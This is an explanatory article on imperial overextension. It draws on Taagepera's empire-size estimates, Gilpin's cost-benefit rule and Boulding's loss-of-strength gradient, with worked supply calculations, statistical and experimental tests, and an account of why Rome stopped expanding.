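# Overextension and the loss of strength with distance as limits on empires

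## What is overextension, and how close has any empire come to ruling the world?

Overextension means holding or seeking territory or commitments that cost more than they bring in. Historians and political scientists use the idea to explain why empires stopped growing and why many later shrank. Large states have existed for about five thousand years. Some of their rulers claimed a right to the whole world, but no state has ever governed much more than a quarter of its land.

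Scholars disagree about what an empire is. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), the Estonian political scientist Rein Taagepera counts any large state as an empire if it answers to no higher ruler and its parts are not themselves sovereign. He disregards what the state calls itself, so his lists include Canada and the United States as well as the Mongols. In *Empires* (1986), the political scientist Michael Doyle instead applies the term wherever one society effectively controls another, formally or informally.

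Formal empire is rule over foreign territory through the ruler's own officials, law and taxes, as in British India. Informal empire is control over a nominally independent state through trade, debt or threats. Taagepera's figures cover formal empire and mostly leave out the informal kind. He counts a tributary state from the date when its tribute became uninterrupted, but he ignores spheres of influence outside official borders. His figure for the Soviet Union therefore omits the states of Eastern Europe after 1945, though Moscow had a large say in their affairs.

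### How large the largest empires were

Taagepera measured most of his areas from maps in historical atlases, either by tracing them with a planimeter, an instrument that gives the area inside an outline, or by counting squares. He compared the results with the Earth's dry land outside Antarctica, which covers 133 million square kilometres. The Roman area below comes from his 1978 paper, and the other two come from his *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997). The population shares are common estimates and much less reliable than the areas.

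| Empire | Peak area (million km²) | Share of the world's land | Rough share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 4.4 (2nd century) | 3% | 30% (year 150) |
| Mongol Empire | 24 (1309) | 18% | 31% (1290) |
| British Empire | 35.5 (1920) | 27% | 23% (1938) |

Rome comes out small. It does not make Taagepera's list of the twenty largest states in history, and China was larger for most of Rome's duration. (His table has an entry every fifty years or so and misses the brief peak under the emperor Trajan in 117, which other lists put at about 5 million.)

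Canada and Australia made up almost half of the British figure, 17.7 of the 35.5 million square kilometres, although by 1920 both had parliaments and governments that ran their domestic affairs. Taagepera counts them as British until they joined the United Nations in 1945. Without them, the empire held 13 percent of the world's land. Much of both countries was also desert or tundra. The Mongol figure has the same weakness. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *The Last Rider Empires (1200 to 1800)*, a chapter of their book *More People, Fewer States*, describe much of the Mongol holding as thinly peopled land that paid tribute under superficial control. States often set records for size by absorbing land where few people lived, but Taagepera points out that states have now divided up all such land except Antarctica. To set a new record, a state would have to take in another state's territory,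 by conquest or by merger.

Taagepera allows for an error of 10 percent in his estimates of empires' areas, which looks optimistic. Most of his atlases date from the 1950s and 1960s, and Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), a post on a history blog, objects that historians have learned a good deal since. A follow-up post, Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires*, compares his numbers with those of other researchers for a dozen or so disputed empires. Most of the areas change by about half depending on who measured them, but one tripled and another shrank by six-sevenths. For the Mongol Empire in 1280, Taagepera gives 22 million square kilometres and notes an atlas that gives 27.5 million. Errors of this size do not change the answer to the question of world rule, since the British Empire would still cover only two-fifths of the land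 if its figure were raised by half.

Population is harder to establish than area. In a 1978 table of what can be known about past empires, Taagepera marked area as measurable, population as "largely guessing" and power as "pure guessing". By 1997 he was estimating populations by combining an empire's territory with figures from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He called the result a second-order estimate, because it includes both errors about the territory and errors about how many people lived there.

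A respectable estimate puts Rome's population at 65 to 75 million in the middle of the second century. That was 26 to 30 percent of humankind if the world held 250 million people, or 34 to 39 percent if it held 190 million. *Rome and China* (Scheidel 2009) puts Rome and Han China together at up to half of humankind, though half is the upper limit. Estimates for Achaemenid Persia, the empire of Cyrus and Darius, vary more widely, from 44 percent of the world's people in popular histories to 12 percent in other reckonings. It would be unwise to say whether Rome or the Mongols ruled the larger share.

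An empire's share of the world's people tends to be well above its share of the land, since empires form where people are. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How Top States Have Become Larger*, offer a rule of thumb that the most populous state's share of the people tends to be the square root of its share of the land. A state with 4 percent of the land would have about 20 percent of the people. The Mongol Empire became the most populous state when it took China. It held 18 percent of the land, so the rule gives it 42 percent of the people, compared with an estimate of 31 percent. The thinly populated steppe presumably accounts for some of the gap. The rule does not apply to empires that led only in area. Britain seems to be one of these, since its share of the people was smaller than its share of the land.

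A single peak also leaves out everybody else. To take in the rest of the world, Taagepera computes an "effective number" of states,

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

where A is the world's land and Aᵢ is the land of each state. One state that held everything would give N = 1, and nine equal states would give 9. Squaring makes large states count for more, so four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent give an N of 3. By area, the world got down to 9 in 1925, with the British Empire near its height, and was back at 24 by 1995. By population it reached about 5 around the year 100 and again after 1800. It has not come close to 1 on either count.

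Most of the large states did not last long either. The Mongol figure is for 1309, when the empire was last formally reunified. A year later its largest piece, the Yuan empire in China and Mongolia, covered 11 million square kilometres. Among 78 large states that had run their full course, Taagepera found that the median one spent 130 years above half of its peak size, a figure that has not risen in five thousand years.

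The size of the largest states has risen, however, and Taagepera extended the trend to estimate when a single state would rule the world. His 1997 estimate was around the year 4000. In 2024, Taagepera and Nemčok put the date around 5000 and considered a world state highly unlikely much before 3000. The thousand-year difference makes the date a weak forecast, and both works include a warning against treating it as one.

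### Where expansion stops paying

A common starting point for explaining why empires stopped expanding is the American political scientist Robert Gilpin's rule, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), that a state expands until the next gain costs as much as it yields. Economists use the same reasoning to say when a firm should stop adding output.

Suppose every province yields 10 a year and the nth province costs 2n a year to hold, so the first costs 2, the second 4, and so on.

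| Province | Yield | Cost | Gain from this province | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | −2 | 18 |
| 7 | 10 | 14 | −4 | 14 |
| 8 | 10 | 16 | −6 | 8 |

The empire gains the most, 20 a year, with either four or five provinces, since the fifth only breaks even. Expanding to eight provinces cuts the gain from 20 to 8 a year, so the sixth, seventh and eighth are overextension in the exact sense.

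A ruler who looks at the empire's total accounts, or at the average province, may not notice that it has grown well past its best size, because the treasury can still be in surplus. At eight provinces it takes in 80 and spends 72. It breaks even at nine and runs a loss only at ten.

Costs can also change. If better roads halve them, so that the nth province costs n, the empire should expand to ten provinces. If instead a neighbour arms and every province costs 4 more to defend, it should stop at three. An empire that already has five is then overextended without having expanded further. The historian Paul Kennedy's "imperial overstretch", in which commitments outgrow the economy that pays for them, can also arise this way.

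The weak spot in Gilpin's rule is the word "yields". Rulers wanted safety, glory and converts as well as taxes, and a historian who adds these in afterwards can make any conquest look worthwhile. The rule can be tested only if someone estimates the costs and yields without looking at what the state then did, which is rarely possible for ancient states. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) offer a rough hint in another chapter of their book. From 3000 BCE to 500 CE, the world as a whole grew more crowded, but the most populous states stayed at 5 to 10 people per square kilometre. They suggest that expansion into emptier regions "may not have paid off", and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

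Each new province tends to be harder to take and hold than the last. Armies weaken and supplies run short far from home, an effect the economist Kenneth Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. Conquered people resist, and garrisons cost money. Distant governors have their own aims, and the ruler cannot watch them closely. At home, taxpayers and factions may refuse to pay for an expansion, or push for one that loses money. Rivals have also combined against leading powers.

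Taagepera's figures give some evidence about distance, at least for early states. Between 2850 and 700 BC no empire exceeded about 1.3 million square kilometres. A circle of that area has a radius of about 650 kilometres, and a mounted messenger without relays covered at most 100 kilometres a day. He concludes that central control tended to fade once a message took more than a week. The Persians, who had relay stations for their messengers, then reached 5 million square kilometres. But they had also found better ways to delegate power to governors and take it back, so their growth does not show how much of the earlier limit was due to slow messages and how much to unreliable governors.

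### Why the record is hard to read

Of the twenty largest states on Taagepera's 1978 list, only the British, Mongol and Russian empires passed 15 million square kilometres. Three cases are too few to show much about what limits an empire's size, particularly since the Mongols moved on horseback and the British had steamships and the telegraph.

An empire's peak size does not show how large an empire could have grown at the time. Taagepera suggests, as a hypothesis, that peaks may mark the limit of what people could then organise, while the troughs between them are more or less random. His later work casts doubt on this. In 1997 he saw no difference in kind between the technology and organisation of Genghis Khan's empire and those of Achaemenid Persia, yet Persia peaked at 5.5 million square kilometres and the Mongols at 24 million, more than four times as much. If he is right, Persia's methods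 could have supported a much larger empire, at least for a short time.

A state may stop expanding because it cannot go further or because its ruler does not want to, and its border looks the same on a map either way. Gilpin's rule does not separate the two. A ruler who declines a sixth province that costs 12 and yields 10 could have taken it, but did not want it at that price. It would help to know whether the cost was too high, perhaps because his army would have starved on the way, or the yield too low, because the province had little worth taking.

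Area can understate or overstate an empire's power. A state that gets what it wants from its neighbours through trade and debt has little reason to annex them, and since the atlases leave out informal control, its restraint can look like weakness. Taagepera notes that as the Ottoman Empire weakened, it lost rich and populous land in the Balkans but made up the area by pushing deeper into the Sahara.

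A failed invasion is some evidence that a ruler wanted a country, since he presumably would not have sent an army otherwise. Timing also helps, because if a state advances as soon as a road or railway opens, cost had probably been holding it back. Letters and council records from the time of the decision are better evidence where they survive, though a ruler who has just lost an army has reason to claim he never wanted the territory.

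## How does distance reduce military strength?

Boulding set out the loss-of-strength gradient in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) and summed it up as "the further, the weaker" (quoted in Pickering 2012, *Proximity, maps and conflict*). A state has its full strength at its home base and can apply less force with every kilometre its army travels from there. Boulding's simpler diagrams show how a state can be much stronger than its neighbour and still be unable to conquer it.

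### Boulding's model

Suppose states A and B lie s kilometres apart. A has home strength a, B has home strength b, and each loses c units of strength per kilometre. A's army reaches B's base with a − cs left, so B is secure at home if

b > a − cs

If B is secure, there is a boundary of equal strength somewhere between the two, where each can apply the same force. Call its distance from A x. A has a − cx left at that point. B is s − x from home and has b − c(s − x). Setting these equal and solving for x gives

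x = (a − b + cs) / 2c

Take a = 100, b = 40, s = 1,000 and c = 0.08. A is two and a half times as strong as B, but its army loses 80 on the way and arrives with 20, so B holds out. The boundary lies 875 kilometres from A and 125 from B, and each side can apply a force of 30 there. A flatter gradient changes the result:

| Gradient c | A's strength at B's base | B's home strength | Boundary of equal strength |
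|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 20 | 40 | 875 km from A |
| 0.06 | 40 | 40 | at B's base |
| 0.04 | 60 | 40 | none |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | none |

At a loss rate of 0.04, A reaches B's base with a strength of 60 and can conquer B. The formula would put the boundary at 1,250 kilometres, but it doesn't apply beyond B's base. Both armies are moving away from home there and weaken at the same rate, so A remains stronger.

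The condition for B's security also determines how far A can conquer. A can conquer a state of strength b at any distance below (a − b)/c, which is 750 kilometres at the steeper gradient of 0.08 and 1,500 at 0.04. Area grows with the square of distance, so halving the gradient quadruples the territory within reach. Of the two states' gradients, only A's affects whether B survives.

If the gradient were zero, states would lose no strength with distance, and the strongest state would be the strongest everywhere. Armies have never had a gradient of zero, though cyber operations may come closer. Even a zero gradient would not guarantee that A ruled the world, because three states with a strength of 40 each would outweigh A if they combined, and they would not lose strength with distance either.

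A can also overpower B without getting any stronger, by moving forces forward before the war. Suppose it keeps 30 of its 100 units of strength at home and stations 70 at a base 750 kilometres out. Those forces have only 250 kilometres left to travel, so they lose 20 units and arrive with 50 against B's 40. To arrive with more than 40 from home, A would need more than 120.

In *Risk Distance*, Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016) interpret Boulding as arguing that, in the Cold War, the United States would gain more by stationing troops in Europe than by adding to its total force, including nuclear weapons, though he hedged this conclusion heavily. They also claim that B could push the boundary towards A even if A had added more strength than B. Under the formula, this is impossible if the gradients stay fixed, because the boundary then depends only on the difference a − b. B would also have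 to reduce how much strength its own forces lose with distance.

This calculation makes forward bases look easier to maintain than they are. The 70 units at the base need food and ammunition, most of which may have to cross the same 750 kilometres, and A has only 30 units left at home. The base helps mainly because A can stock it slowly in peacetime, when nobody is attacking the convoys.

The model has a larger gap for empires because it treats home strength as fixed. A conquered province that supplies food and recruits can become a base for the next conquest, and an empire that can do this repeatedly has no fixed radius. Its reach depends on how much each province can contribute after supporting its own garrison.

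### Why armies weaken as they travel

Much of the loss comes from supply. Suppose a pack animal carries 100 kilograms and eats 5 kilograms of feed a day, and there is no grazing on the way. It must carry feed for the return journey too, so each day's travel outward uses 10 kilograms of its load. After d days out it can deliver

100 − 10d kilograms

An animal can deliver 60 kilograms after four days and nothing after ten. The load falls in a straight line, as strength does in Boulding's model, but the number of animals an army needs rises much faster, because over longer distances each animal delivers less per trip and makes fewer trips.

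Take an army of 10,000 whose members eat a kilogram of food a day each, or 10 tonnes in all. If the animals never rest, the army needs this many of them on the road:

| Days out | Delivered per trip (kg) | Days per round trip | Animals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 500 |
| 4 | 60 | 8 | about 1,330 |
| 6 | 40 | 12 | 3,000 |
| 8 | 20 | 16 | 8,000 |
| 9 | 10 | 18 | 18,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | no number is enough |

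An army eight days out is four times as far away as one two days out, but it needs sixteen times as many animals. Drivers and guards, who also eat, would make this worse. A commander with only 3,000 animals can feed the whole army six days out, but at eight days he can feed fewer than 4,000 people. He must leave the rest behind, so his army loses more than half its strength before it meets an enemy.

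The ten-day limit has exceptions. If the animals can graze, they can deliver nearly the full load at almost any distance. If the army eats them on arrival, they need no feed for the return and the limit becomes twenty days. Depots of feed along the route also extend the limit, but other animals have to fill them first, and those animals eat on the way. An army can also take food from people along its route, as long as they have some.

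Ships have much less of this problem because the crew eats only a tiny part of the cargo. Water transport was much cheaper than land transport for Rome and still is for modern armies. Using a single rate of loss for a whole continent is therefore crude, since the same army may lose far more strength over a hundred kilometres of mountains than over a thousand kilometres of sea.

### Long haul and local distribution

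The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter used this difference to challenge the idea that distance reduces military strength. During the Vietnam War, critics of American policy often pointed out that the United States was fighting eight or ten thousand miles from home against an enemy close to its own bases. Wohlstetter (1968), in *Strength, Interest and New Technologies*, replied that the long haul to the theatre of war was cheap and that local distribution limited how much reached the troops. Local distribution depended on harbours, roads, railways, terrain and weather, not on how far the supplies had come.

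He drew on logistics studies of several possible wars and the Korean War. On the border between Thailand and Laos, the United States could deliver four times as much from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450. In parts of Iran, the United States and the neighbouring Soviet Union could deliver about the same amount. The United States might have shipped 200,000 tons a day to Calcutta for a war in the Himalayas, but supplies for the forces in the mountains came to only tons a day. He calculated that another 2,000 miles would have added less than 0.3 percent to the annual cost of the war in Korea. At that rate, even a supply line halfway round the world would add less than 2 percent.

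Except for Korea, these are estimates of what each side could have delivered, and no war tested them. They also assume that the ships arrive. The United States controlled the Pacific in the 1950s and 1960s, but an enemy with submarines could have made the long haul much more expensive. Wohlstetter was also arguing for the United States to keep its distant commitments. But he did not think that cheap transport made the country all-powerful. He thought it might fight some wars badly almost anywhere, particularly revolutionary ones, and he pointed to Cuba, which was small and nearby but had not yielded to American strength.

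His figures show that Boulding's model needs more than one value of c. Suppose A's army loses 0.001 units of strength per kilometre at sea and 0.1 on land. It loses 8 units sailing 8,000 kilometres, then 30 marching 300 kilometres inland. If A's generals looked only at the total distance, they would wrongly conclude that most of the loss happened at sea. A nearby defender may have to use the same bad roads, which is why China did so poorly in the Thai comparison.

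The same problem arose in Afghanistan decades later. Demarest and colleagues recall an office discussion that put the cost of an American soldier's lunch in Arghandab, near Kandahar, at around $130. The food went by lorry from the port of Karachi, and rumour had it that $20 of that might end up with the Taliban. They had no written source for either figure, so this is an anecdote, but the overland leg was the expensive part of the journey, as Wohlstetter would have expected.

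Stocks placed in advance can make up for a poor local network. Ukraine did something similar with weapons in June 2025, using Russia's own roads for both long-distance transport and local distribution. Its security service drove small drones across Russia in lorries, parked near several air bases and launched the drones at the bombers there. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones could not have flown that far, but they only had to cover the last few kilometres.

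However, this was a raid, and after hitting their targets the drones did not need the food and reinforcements that troops would have needed to hold one of those air bases for a week. The plan also depended on nobody looking inside the lorries, which makes it harder to repeat.

### Has technology flattened the gradient?

Boulding came to think that distance had lost at least some of its effect on military strength. According to Catholicgauze's *Loss of Strength Gradient* (2010), a post on a geography blog, he saw strategic bombers, air transport and intercontinental missiles as a military revolution of the twentieth century. Wohlstetter expected the trend to continue. The C-5A, a cargo aircraft about to enter service, would carry a ton for a mile at a tenth of the cost of the old DC-3, and he thought new technology would cut the cost of long journeys more than the cost of short ones.

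Kieran Webb defended the gradient in *The Continued Importance of Geographic Distance and Boulding's Loss of Strength Gradient* (2007). According to the Military Wiki's summary, he argued that any fall in the importance of distance is temporary, whether it comes from easier transport or from air power replacing ground forces stationed near the fighting. An enemy can adopt better transport too or find ways to attack it. Great powers also decline, so a country that brings its troops home because it has the best transport fleet may later lose that advantage.

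Webb is more convincing on armies than on missiles. Although air transport had existed for decades by the Gulf War of 1991, ships still carried about 85 percent of the dry cargo that came from outside the region. An intercontinental missile, however, does about as much damage at 9,000 kilometres as at 6,000. A state with such missiles can destroy a distant city without being able to govern it, which is what an empire needs to do.

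### Statistical tests

A direct test would measure how much force states can apply at different distances. In 1962 Boulding thought a measure of strength would be difficult but possible to construct. By 1989, Pickering notes, he had decided it was "virtually impossible". Researchers have mostly counted wars and disputes instead, to see whether states that are far apart fight less often.

Researchers also have to decide where to measure distance from. The capitals of Mexico and the United States are about 3,000 kilometres apart, although the two countries share a border. In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita adjusted each state's strength for the distance between its seat of power and the place where it must use that strength. Unlike Boulding's single line, his version can make the distance from A to B differ from the distance from B to A.

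Pickering drew new maps of every state for each year from 1946 to 2010 and used them to compute ten measures of distance, including the distances between two states' capitals, their nearest points and their farthest points, and the distance from one state's capital to the other's nearest border. He left out most overseas possessions, because counting French Guiana would have made France a neighbour of Brazil, and he also left out distant military bases.

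His first test covers 553,274 cases, each a pair of states in one year between 1946 and 2001. Only 294 were cases of war. Conflict fell significantly with distance on every measure he tried. When distance is measured between the two states' nearest points, his coefficients imply that the odds of war drop by about 27 percent for every 1,000 kilometres. States that share a border would have about a 1 in 470 chance of being at war with each other in a given year, and states 5,000 kilometres apart about 1 in 2,200.

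A second test covers 1946 to 1998 and includes military disputes short of war. Pickering compared pairs of states at the 5th percentile of distance with pairs at the 95th. The close pairs were 33 times as likely to be in a dispute when distance was measured as an average, but only 4.7 times as likely when it was measured between nearest points. The second figure is probably smaller because the 5th percentile of the nearest-point measure is already 507 kilometres, which excludes bordering states, where disputes are most common. Pickering does not claim that one measure is best, but such a large gap between the results makes it hard to say how steep the gradient is.

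One test of Bueno de Mesquita's idea used the distance from one state's capital to the other's nearest border, and then the reverse, from the border to the capital. Both measures gave a coefficient of −0.0004477, probably because the data list every pair of states twice, once in each direction, so swapping the measures changes almost nothing. The test supports a general link between conflict and distance, but it can't show that Bueno de Mesquita's direction is the right one.

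None of this shows that strength falls with distance. Neighbours have borders to fight over as well as armies that can reach each other, and Pickering's review of the literature includes both explanations. Overseas bases also make it unclear where to measure distance from. When the United States entered the Korean War, its first ground troops came from Japan. In the statistics this is a war between distant states, even though those troops travelled only a short way.

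Political scientists also disagree about whether states fight more when they are evenly matched or when one is much stronger. Hulme, Gartzke, Braithwaite and colleagues (2025), in *Power, Parity, and Place*, argue that scholars go wrong in this debate when they ignore the loss-of-strength gradient. In the worked example, A has a strength of 100 and B has 40, so a table of national power would list them as unequal. But they are equal in a fight 875 kilometres from A, and B is twice as strong as A at B's base. Researchers who want to know whether equality leads to war therefore have to specify where the war would take place.

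Civil wars come closer to testing strength itself, because the government's army starts from a known place. Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, applied Boulding's idea about the reach of states to the location of civil wars. *Capital gains* (2026) examines how well government troops fight at different distances from the capital. It treats distance as a handicap and argues that the effect changes when rulers set up rival armed forces to protect themselves from coups. If so, some of the loss of strength that seems to come from supply problems may come from how a ruler has organised the army.

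### A laboratory experiment

In *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, Adamson and Kimbrough (2018) turned Boulding's line into a game played for money. Two players had bases at opposite ends of a row of five battlefields, each worth 2,000 units of experimental money. At each battlefield, a player decided whether to pay a fixed fee to enter and then how much effort to buy. A unit of effort cost 3 at the player's own base and 3 more for each step away, up to 15 at the opponent's base. The players divided each prize in proportion to their efforts, and a player who entered alone could take all of it.

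In theory, whether clear territories form should depend on the entry fee. With a fee of 10, both players should enter every battlefield but put in less effort farther from home. With a fee of 350, they should always enter the three nearest battlefields, but enter the fourth only 70 percent of the time and the opponent's base 28 percent of the time.

In the main version, 72 people played 16 rounds at each fee. In the last five rounds at each fee, players entered the battlefield at their opponent's base about 77 percent of the time when the fee was low and about 43 percent when it was high. Both figures differ from the predictions, but the higher fee kept more players out of distant battlefields, as predicted. Another 72 people, who played without knowing how effort turned into winnings and met the same opponent every round, behaved in much the same way.

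Boulding's diagram has no entry fee. If fighting only becomes more expensive with distance, a player may still find a little distant fighting worthwhile, so the two sides contest everything. Exclusive territory appears when a player must also pay a large sum before fighting at all, as a state does when it raises an expedition or builds a port. The published version, Adamson and Kimbrough's *The supply side determinants of territory* (2023), reports that the two kinds of cost reinforce each other and suggests that this helps explain why new transport technologies have led to new borders.

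The experiment tests how people respond when distance is expensive. It can't show that real armies lose strength with distance, because Adamson and Kimbrough set the prices. The players were recruited at a Californian university and earned about $30 each for two hours. A ruler deciding on a distant campaign usually has to guess what it will cost, and may find out only after the army has left.

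## Why did the Roman Empire stop expanding?

Rome won most of its empire between the third century BC and the first years CE. In 9 CE, Germanic fighters destroyed three legions in the Teutoburg Forest, east of the Rhine, and conquest slowed sharply. Later emperors still took Britain and Dacia (roughly modern Romania), and Trajan briefly held Mesopotamia.

Historians have offered several reasons for the slowdown. New provinces may have cost more than they brought in, or been too far from water transport to supply. The army may already have been taking most of the state's money. Emperors may have feared generals who won too much, and the peoples beyond the frontier may have had too few towns and too little surplus to be worth ruling. A good explanation has to account for the later conquests as well as the halt.

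### Germany from Teutoburg to the recall of Germanicus

By 9 CE, Roman armies had been campaigning between the Rhine and the Elbe for two decades, and the governor, Quinctilius Varus, was treating the region as a province. Arminius, a chief of the Cherusci who had served in the Roman army, led Varus into an ambush. Florus, whose account appears in the Dickinson College Commentaries, remarked that a province is harder to hold than to create, and blamed Varus for issuing edicts to people whom Rome had beaten but not subdued.

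Varus's defeat came just as Rome finished putting down a three-year revolt in the western Balkans. Augustus pulled his forces back to the left bank of the Rhine and did not replace the lost legions. Kagan (2006), in *Redefining Roman Grand Strategy*, counts 28 legions before the defeat and 25 after it, so Varus lost more than a tenth of Rome's legions.

Augustus died five years later. According to Tacitus, in *The Annals* (A. S. Kline's 2017 translation), he left a handwritten statement of the empire's troops, fleets, provinces, taxes and payments, and advised keeping the empire within its present borders. Tacitus could not tell whether Augustus gave this advice out of fear or jealousy of his own achievements. Cassius Dio, in his *Roman History*, says the reason was that a larger empire would be hard to guard and Rome might lose what it already had.

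Dio also claims that Augustus had always followed this principle, which is hard to believe because Augustus had spent decades conquering. Suetonius, quoted in Antigone's *Roman Restraint* (2025), similarly says that Augustus never wantonly invaded anyone. But Ancient Roman History's *Augustan Military Policy* points out that Suetonius says this right after a long list of the peoples Augustus had conquered. De Sanctis, in *Fines auxi. Augusto e i limiti dell'impero*, finds that court poets and official art celebrated a universal empire at least until Teutoburg. Augustus may have changed his mind late in life, or his successor, Tiberius, may have wanted the dead emperor's authority for a policy of his own.

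Germanicus, the nephew and adopted son of Tiberius, commanded eight legions on the Rhine, almost a third of Rome's legions. Tacitus thought that Rome was fighting there more to recover its reputation than to gain territory. Germanicus won his battles on open ground, but long marches wore out his men, Gaul was running short of horses, and the Germans kept ambushing his baggage train. In 16 CE he built a thousand ships to carry troops and supplies together along the coast and up the rivers. He won twice more, but a storm scattered the fleet on the way home.

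Germanicus asked for one more year to finish the war in Germany. Tiberius refused, saying that he had achieved more by diplomacy than by force on his own nine missions there, and that the Cherusci could be left to fight each other. Tacitus believed that another summer might have ended the war and that Tiberius acted out of jealousy. But Tacitus also reports that the Germans attacked again soon after a crushing defeat, so it's not obvious that another summer would have settled anything. Edwards credits Tiberius's diplomacy with bringing down both Arminius, whose own relatives killed him, and the rival king Maroboduus.

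### The conquests that came later

Tiberius largely kept to the advice, but several of his successors did not. These were the main additions outside existing client kingdoms, along with Arabia, which had been one:

| Date | Territory | Who commanded | How long Rome kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 43 | Britain | governors, with the emperor Claudius present for 16 days | until about 410 |
| 101–106 | Dacia | Trajan | until the 270s |
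| 106 | Arabia | the governor of Syria | about five centuries |
| 114–117 | Armenia and Mesopotamia | Trajan | until 117 |
| About 140 | southern Scotland | the governor of Britain | about 20 years |
| 190s | northern Mesopotamia | Septimius Severus | much of it until 363, with interruptions |

Trajan's eastern war went furthest. He took the Parthian capital, Ctesiphon, near modern Baghdad, and reached the Persian Gulf. Revolts then broke out behind him in Mesopotamia, while Jewish communities rebelled in Egypt, Cyprus and Cyrene. He died in 117, and his successor, Hadrian, gave up Mesopotamia and returned Armenia to a client king.

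### Did conquest pay?

The Greek geographer Strabo, writing in the early first century, calculated that Rome would make no profit by collecting tribute from Britain. In a passage reproduced in *Britons and Iernians (Irish)* (Harland, 2022), he reports that British chieftains had made friends with Augustus and already paid heavy duties on trade with Gaul. Collecting tribute as well would require at least one legion and some cavalry, and the army would cost as much as the tribute brought in. Rome would also have to lower the duties.

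Call the tribute T, the cost of the army A and the lost duties D. Conquest would then change Rome's yearly income by

T − A − D

If T equals A, as Strabo thought, Rome loses D every year by conquering Britain. He compared conquest with the income Rome already had, which is the right comparison under Gilpin's rule.

Strabo may have been making excuses for Augustus, who never conquered Britain even though the poet Horace had promised that he would add the Britons to the empire. But the British chieftains' friendship with Rome seems to have been real, since they sent home some of Germanicus's shipwrecked soldiers in 16 CE.

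A generation later, Claudius invaded with four legions, and in the second century Britain usually had three, which was three times Strabo's minimum. Appian, writing in the middle of that century, says in the preface to his *Roman History* that even the part of Britain Rome held was not very profitable. Strabo's estimate of the return was therefore probably about right, or too generous. Rome invaded anyway because Claudius, who had come to power only two years earlier with no military record, needed a victory more than tribute.

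Appian is good evidence for the cost explanation elsewhere. He had seen envoys from poor peoples offer to become Roman subjects, and the emperor refused them as useless. But he also says that the Romans spent more on some subject nations than they received from them, because they thought giving them up would be dishonourable. An emperor might therefore refuse a province that he would have kept if his predecessor had already taken it. Profit explains the refusals quite well, but it is a much worse explanation for Britain, or for northern Mesopotamia, which Cassius Dio complained yielded little and cost a great deal.

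### Ships, rivers and wagons

In 301, the emperor Diocletian issued an edict that set maximum prices for goods and transport across the empire. Historians use it to compare the cost of moving freight by different routes. ORBIS, a model of Roman travel that Walter Scheidel and Elijah Meeks built at Stanford, draws on these prices. For the same weight and distance, its approximate price ratios are:

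| Route | Relative cost | Distance for the price of 1,000 km by sea |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 | 1,000 km |
| Downriver | 5 | 200 km |
| Upriver | 10 | 100 km |
| Wagon | about 50 | 20 km |

At these rates, carting grain 75 kilometres costs as much as shipping it the length of the Mediterranean. Supplying a fort 150 kilometres up a German river costs as much as shipping the same supplies 1,500 kilometres by sea. Covering those 150 kilometres by wagon would cost as much as shipping them 7,500 kilometres by sea.

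These numbers are rough. The edict lists maximum legal prices from a time of high inflation, three centuries after Teutoburg, and other calculations from it put road transport at closer to 30 times the price of sea transport. ORBIS isn't independent evidence for the ratios because its prices come from the edict. The army could also requisition animals and grain without paying the market rate. Still, sea transport was far cheaper on any version of the figures.

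The lower cost of transport by water fits Germanicus's decision to build a fleet. It also suggests that Britain was easier to reach than inland Germany, since Strabo records that Caesar crossed the Channel between nightfall and the middle of the next morning. But rivers could have carried supplies into parts of Germany, as Germanicus showed before the storm hit. Transport costs explain where Rome could attack better than they explain what it could keep. Trajan could send ships down the Euphrates, which helped him reach the Gulf but did nothing to stop the revolts behind him.

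Roman armies could also still go deep into Germany long after Augustus. In 2008, archaeologists identified a battlefield at the Harzhorn, a ridge in Lower Saxony more than 200 kilometres east of the Rhine. Coins and weapons date the fighting to the third century, probably to a campaign of 235. Rome could evidently feed an army there for a summer, more than two hundred years after it had supposedly given up invading Germany.

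### What the army cost

The historian Richard Duncan-Jones estimated that the army took about three-quarters of the imperial budget around AD 150. Other estimates are closer to half. No imperial accounts survive, so all these estimates depend on assumptions about how many soldiers there were, how much they were paid and how many units were under strength.

If the army accounted for three-quarters of total spending, replacing Varus's three legions and their auxiliary troops would have raised the army's cost by about 12 percent and total spending by 9 percent. Augustus could hardly afford that. In 6 CE he had introduced a 5 percent tax on inheritances to help pay soldiers' retirement bonuses, and wealthy citizens resented it. The army could barely cover its existing posts, so it had few men to spare for garrisoning Germany.

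The budget therefore explains the pause after 9 CE rather well, but it explains a permanent halt less well. Kagan puts the whole army at no more than 336,000 men under Augustus and at 400,000 to 450,000 under Severus, so later emperors paid for at least 19 percent more soldiers. Emperors could also move the soldiers they had. Three of the four legions that invaded Britain came from the Rhine, where the frontier had become quieter. And conquest could bring in money quickly, as when Trajan captured Dacia's treasure and gold mines.

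### Emperors and their generals

A general who conquered a province gained the fame, money and loyal army he needed to seize the throne. According to Tacitus, Tiberius feared that Germanicus might do this and used trouble in the East as a pretext to separate him from his legions.

The clearest case is Corbulo, whom Claudius sent to the lower Rhine in 47. He commanded about a seventh of the Roman army, according to *Gnaeus Domitius Corbulo*, a biography on the history site Livius. He restored discipline, drove off raiders and settled the Frisians under a new senate, magistrates and laws. He was preparing to camp in enemy territory when Claudius ordered him back across the Rhine. Tacitus, in the text at Classical Wisdom, reports that people had been asking why Corbulo was provoking the Germans, since a defeat would hurt the state and a victory would make him dangerous to "a timid emperor".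 Corbulo remarked that earlier Roman generals had been lucky, and put his soldiers to work on a canal.

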